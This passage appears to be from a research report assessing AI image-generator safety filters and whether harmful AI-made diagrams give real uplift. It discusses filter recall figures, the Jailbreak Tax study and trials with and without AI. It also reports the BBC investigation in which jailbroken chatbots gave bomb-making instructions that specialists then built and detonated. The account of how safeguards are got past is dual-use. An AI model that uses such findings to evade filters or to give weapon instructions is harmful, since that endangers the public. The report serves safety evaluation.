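Raising recall from 91% to 100% would catch only nine more harmful pictures and would hardly change the precision. Lowering the false positive rate matters far more to ordinary users. Researchers would need to test the filter on about 33,000 harmless pictures, with no false alarms, to show with the same confidence that at least half its alarms would be right.

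At the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, a false positive rate of 1.5% would mean about 60 million false alarms a week, far too many for people to review. That rate is the highest the test results allow, and the real one could be much lower. But the test used only 200 pictures, all of them easy, so it can't show whether the filter is ready for wide use or would raise an intolerable number of false alarms.

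A developer can reduce the problem by using one filter to select suspicious pictures and a slower, more thorough one to decide which ones to block. This works only if the second filter doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, such as flagging a harmless chemistry worksheet.

### What OpenAI reports about its own filters

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it said the feature benefited from its existing safety infrastructure. In later safety documents, OpenAI traces its current image and text filters to that launch.

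OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives the most detailed results. The company ran test requests and counted how many of the resulting forbidden pictures the filters would have stopped. A grading model decided which pictures were forbidden by judging each one ten times and taking the consensus.

| Filter | Recall, standard mode | Recall, thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the written request | 77.2% | 47.8% |
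| On the images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The two filters work well together, because a picture that got past one usually did not get past the other. In standard mode, the request filter missed 22.8% of the forbidden pictures and the image filter missed 12.7%. Both filters missed 3.9% (27 of 685), compared with about 2.9% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

Filters catch a smaller share of the forbidden pictures made in thinking mode, but that mode produces far fewer of them, so it isn't less safe overall. The forbidden pictures it still produces are probably harder to recognise.

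Images 2.5 checks requests with a language model instead of the earlier text classifiers. OpenAI says it also examines uploaded pictures and written requests together to detect malicious edits, which should help when neither is suspicious alone.

OpenAI's published results for Images 2.5 can also be used to estimate the share of unsafe outputs that the filters blocked. The generator has two versions, Sunburst and Flare.

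| Type of request | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| Sexual | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 80% | 78% | 74% |

Wrongdoing had the lowest rate of any category for all three generators. Each percentage is based on only about 30 unsafe results, which is too few to compare the generators reliably. But the gap between wrongdoing and sexual content is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with nudity being easier to recognise than dangerous instructions.

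All these rates depend on OpenAI's definition of an unsafe picture. If that definition omits a kind of harmful diagram, the grader will count such diagrams as safe, and letting them through won't count as a filter error.

OpenAI tested the monitor that enforces its biological policy for Images 2.0 on 772 images in that risk area, and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text filters. It said the same about Images 2.5, but did not publish the rates for either. Precision in a test depends on how many of the test images are harmful, so even a high figure would not show how many false alarms to expect among billions of ordinary pictures.

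OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse afterwards, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of it. Several alarms from one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single alarm, which partly makes up for a filter's low precision. But the alarms are not independent, because a chemistry teacher who draws similar diagrams every week could trigger the same false alarm each time.

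OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for Images 2.6, released in November 2026. The documents for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no false positive rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless pictures those filters block for each dangerous one they stop.

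## Evidence on whether the pictures would help someone do harm

How serious it is for filters to miss a picture depends on whether the picture would help anyone do harm. Suppose 100 beginners ask the bakery's image generator for a lemon cake recipe card, and it draws 90 cards. Of those, 60 contain a whole recipe, 30 recipes are correct, and 20 beginners manage to bake the cake. But 15 of those 20 could have baked one just as good with a free recipe from the internet. The attack success rate could be as high as 90%, although the generator made a difference to only five people.

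Those five people are the uplift, the added ability that a person gains from the AI. Researchers can estimate it by comparing people who have the AI with similar people who don't:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Here the difference is 20% − 15%, or 5 percentage points. A picture has to meet several conditions before it adds to someone's ability to do harm, and most studies check only the early ones.

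| Test | What it means for a recipe card | Evidence that addresses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On topic | The card is about the lemon cake | Nearly all the studies of pictures |
| Complete | It has every ingredient, quantity and step | Azulay and colleagues for written answers, and Zhu and colleagues for pictures, compared with what the user asked for |
| Correct | The recipe makes a lemon cake | The GAO's and BBC's expert checks of attack plans |
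| Usable | A beginner can follow it | Trials in which beginners attempt the task |
| Better than the alternatives | The beginner does better than with a search engine | Trials that include a group without AI |

The picture studies check at most whether dangerous technical diagrams are complete, not whether they are correct. OpenAI's knowledge tests of Images 2.5 did check correctness, but only of the final answer.

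### How usable the pictures look

FVH-Bench includes a usability scale for rating how well a picture serves the harmful purpose behind the request. The judges work from a narrow description of that purpose, written before anyone looks at the pictures, so every generator is judged against the same purpose. They must imagine an ordinary viewer who can read the language but hasn't seen the request, and they can't assume the viewer will repair the picture or fill in what is missing.

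| Score | Meaning | A recipe card that might get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No recognisable help | A photograph of the cake |
| 2 | Some relevant content, but a decisive obstacle | A card with mostly unreadable steps |
| 3 | Meaningful help, but a major weakness | A readable card with several steps in a confusing order |
| 4 | Clear help, with minor weaknesses | A clear card with one smudged label |
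| 5 | Clear help, with no significant weakness | A clear, well-organised card |

For guidance on dangerous actions, the judges consider whether a viewer can read the instructions, whether the steps and arrows connect sensibly, and whether the layout provides real guidance. A serious failure in any of these limits the score to 2 or 3. But the judges are told not to verify dangerous procedures, so a clear picture of a wrong procedure could still score 5.

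Generators' average usability scores ranged from 3.46 for Wan 2.7 Image to 4.20 for GPT Image 2. The average across all 11 generators was 3.87, compared with 4.46 for how fully the pictures showed the requested harm. Every generator scored lower on usability than on this second measure, and the placeholders in the requests are one likely reason.

An average near 4 means the judges thought most pictures would serve their purpose fairly well. Their judgment is more plausible for a leaflet of dangerous medical advice than for a technical procedure with missing details.

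Zhu and colleagues also examined which aspects of picture quality correlated with usability, after accounting for differences between generators and between requests. For guidance on dangerous actions, structure and layout had a correlation of 0.50 with usability. This makes sense, since a viewer can't follow a procedure if the arrows lead to the wrong boxes. However, the same three models scored both, so a picture that looked good overall could have received higher scores on each.

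### Pictures compared with the same request in words

A separate test measured whether people find harmful material more useful as a picture than as text. It used 100 picture-text pairs, 20 for each of the five harmful functions. Five trained raters scored both versions from 1 to 5. The sessions were a week apart so that raters were less likely to remember the other version.

The pictures scored higher for all five functions. The gaps were largest for fake evidence and fake digital interfaces, probably because those depend heavily on appearance. For example, a typed statement that someone holds a medical licence is barely evidence, but a picture of the licence might fool people.

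Fake evidence also had the lowest average usability of the five functions in the main test, at 3.57. The two results are compatible because turning a false claim into a realistic record can improve it a great deal and still leave obvious faults.

Pictures had a smaller advantage for technical guidance than for fake records. This makes sense because guidance depends less on looking authentic, and a sentence can often convey what a diagram shows about how parts connect. The raters still preferred pictures for guidance on dangerous actions, which is some evidence that a drawing can make instructions easier to understand.

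But the comparison was not entirely fair to the text. The researchers produced each text version by rewriting the request that had generated the picture, removing descriptions of layout and adding no explanations. In a flowchart, the layout shows which step comes next, so removing it could make the text less useful. The generator could also add content missing from the text. The raters may therefore have preferred some pictures for their extra information rather than their form.

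The text was also not what a chatbot would have written if asked the same question. A typed answer might be longer and more precise than a poster, so this test does not show that a diagram would help someone more than a full written answer.

Most importantly, nobody tried to carry out any of the procedures, so the scores measure only how useful the material appeared to trained raters. All five raters could give a high score to a diagram with a serious mistake if none of them had the expertise to spot it.

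### Whether the technical content is right

None of the three main studies of picture output checked whether technical instructions were correct. FVH-Bench includes a score that measures mainly how closely a picture matches its request, not whether it is factually accurate. Nine of the 11 generators averaged above 4 on that score, and GPT Image 2 had the highest average, 4.64.

Even a small error rate can ruin a technical diagram. If a diagram has n essential details, and each is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is:

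q^n

If a diagram has 20 details and each is 95% likely to be correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 36%. At 99% each, it rises to 82%. These error rates are invented, and real mistakes probably cluster in the harder diagrams, but the example shows why a mostly correct picture may not be good enough. On the FVH-Bench scale for text and data in a picture, a score of 4 out of 5 allows for small mistakes that need correcting, and a beginner may not know which labels to correct.

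Code-writing models draw mathematical diagrams better than image generators do, which suggests that image generators have more trouble putting parts in exactly the right place. This difference doesn't show how often image generators get wiring diagrams or laboratory procedures wrong, and they improve quickly.

A jailbreak can also make the content less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this with mathematics problems, whose answers researchers can check without handling anything dangerous. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, was instructed to refuse such problems, and the researchers used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. On the hardest problems, two of the attacks reduced the model's normal accuracy by more than 40%, and another reduced it by more than 80%. If the model normally solved 50 problems out of 100, an 80% reduction would mean it solved only 10.

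The jailbroken model made mistakes in its reasoning, so its answers could look complete and still be wrong. Harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses in accuracy. The size of the loss did depend on the type of attack, so no single correction can convert an attack success rate into a rate of correct answers.

These results agree with Souly and colleagues' finding that effective text jailbreaks often make answers worse. But they come only from text and an older model, so we don't know how much quality is lost with pictures.

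The pictures may lose no accuracy when the generator doesn't need a jailbreak, as with most of the FVH-Bench requests, because the person can ask directly instead of disguising the request in a way that degrades the output. Accuracy then depends on how much relevant information the generator has learned and how well it can draw.

### What trials with and without AI have found

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how many complete the task. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group does better just because its members are more talented. The group without AI can still use the internet, since a real attacker could too.

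*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

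| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The AI group did no better on the main measure, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

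Other results suggest modest uplift. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the success rate.

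The trial did not test diagrams made by AI, which matter most here. About 60% of the AI group did upload images for the models to analyse, and people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence about whether images help, because the trial did not assign people to use them.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey hands-on skills better than text does. That could be a reason to worry about AI that can draw, but a generated diagram would provide uplift only if it added something to the videos and pictures already online. A still drawing of someone handling cells may be a poor substitute for a video of it.

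In one of the harder tasks, the models also often recommended the wrong materials or produced wrong genetic sequences. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was about as likely as the other group to ask for the right ones. Neat diagrams of these wrong answers would not have helped, and might have made the mistakes more convincing.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is a good reason not to treat FVH-Bench's usability ratings as a measure of uplift, since the raters never had to use the pictures.

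AI helped novices far more in a study of biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. The AI group was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had an expert score.

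The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the result doesn't show that AI turns novices into experts. The study was also small, with 47 people in one group and 10 in the other. Those 10 alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. The study compared access to AI with no access, so it can't separate the effect of any pictures from that of text.

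The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices were failing to draw out the best answers or to recognise good ones. A clear diagram might help with that, but nobody tested it. 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If a model will already answer in words, turning the request into a picture doesn't give the user any new access.

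Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the multiples of about 4 and about 1.4. Answering a question requires knowledge, while growing cells also requires practice, equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The two studies also used different participants and measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

Both studies used models from 2025. Current models are much more capable and might provide more uplift, particularly where the older models' mistakes held people back.

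### Expert checks and the BBC investigation

Trials are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically have novices practise building weapons, so they often have experts grade the models' answers instead. In February 2026, the firm Alice tested leading models by posing as lone actors interested in dangerous weapons, according to an article from the research network GNET. Specialists with doctoral-level knowledge of chemistry and biology then reviewed the answers.

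An expert can catch mistakes that a judge model would miss. But when an expert confirms that an answer is accurate, that doesn't show that a novice could use it or that it improves on a textbook. Zhang and colleagues also warn that human experts are reaching the point where they can no longer reliably evaluate the strongest models.

*BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (bdnews24.com, 8 December 2026) reports that chatbots including versions of Grok and Gemini gave the BBC instructions for making a bomb. Licensed specialists used the instructions to build a device and detonated it at a controlled site. Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, called the instructions credible.

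Faisal (2026) reports in *BBC Investigation* that the BBC obtained the instructions in April. When it repeated the same jailbreaks four months later, most of the models it tried refused. In October, the safety company FAR.AI used similar techniques and again got detailed information from many models, including versions of Grok and Gemini. Google said the model in the original test was no longer available and that its latest updates block known jailbreak methods.

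It is unclear whether the BBC's chatbot investigation involved pictures. The bdnews24.com article doesn't mention them, and Reporteri's *AI Chatbots Gave BBC Bomb-Making Instructions* (2026) notes that the BBC is withholding its specific methods for safety reasons. The investigation is therefore evidence about what chatbots will reveal, not about drawings or diagrams.

It is still the strongest evidence here that a jailbroken answer can be correct, because the specialists physically tested the instructions. The GAO's investigators had relied on research and expert opinion to decide that their plans were feasible. But one successful device shows only that at least one set of instructions was good enough, and we can't tell from it how many others would have failed.

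The people who built the device were also specialists who could notice mistakes, fill gaps in the instructions and work safely, and they had legal access to the materials. A beginner with the same instructions might fail or be injured. James Milnes, a former weapons specialist at the British defence ministry and NATO, told the radio station LBC that AI can speed up learning but "does not replace real capability", and that the main constraints on chemical and biological weapons are still intent, materials and practical skill.

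The BBC's test also had no comparison with ordinary sources. Experts interviewed by the German broadcaster DW said a would-be terrorist can already find information about making bombs fairly easily online. If so, AI might save time or answer follow-up questions without revealing much new information. That would still count as uplift if it led more people to succeed, but a detonation by specialists can't show whether it does.

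### A trial that would isolate what a diagram adds

Researchers could measure the effect of a diagram with harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones in structure. Participants might wire a toy, assemble a small machine or follow a safe laboratory procedure. Everyone would have the internet, and the researchers would randomly assign them to four groups:

| | No AI diagram | AI diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
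| **No written AI answer** | Internet only | Internet and diagram |
| **Written AI answer** | Internet and text | Internet, text and diagram |

How the researchers would measure a diagram's benefit depends on whether the person already has a written answer. Someone whose chatbot refuses in words but agrees to draw has a diagram and the internet, so the researchers would compare the diagram group with the internet-only group. Someone who already has a written answer gains only what the diagram adds to it, so they would compare the two groups that have text, with and without the diagram.

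The diagram and the written answer would need to contain the same information. Otherwise the trial could repeat the problem in the FVH-Bench comparison, where a picture may have scored higher because it contained more information. Researchers would also have to use the generator's first diagrams, mistakes included, rather than choosing the best ones. An extra group given expert-corrected diagrams would show how much those mistakes matter and how much more useful the diagrams could become as generators improve.

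Assessors would judge the finished objects without knowing which group made them. They would record whether each object worked, how long it took to make and how many attempts the person needed. Asking participants to rate the diagrams' usefulness would also be worthwhile, mainly to find out whether the ratings predict success.

The trial would need to be fairly large. With success rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

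n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a diagram raised success from 40% to 55%, a trial would need about 170 people per group, or 680 across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 people per group, which would be impractical for an eight-week laboratory trial but possible for a task that takes an hour.

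The answer would depend on the tasks chosen, since a diagram probably helps more with wiring, where the arrangement of the parts matters, than with a list of quantities. The researchers would need to test several tasks of each kind and should report the results for each kind separately. The results would still only be a guide to dangerous tasks, where materials can be hard to get and a single mistake can be fatal.
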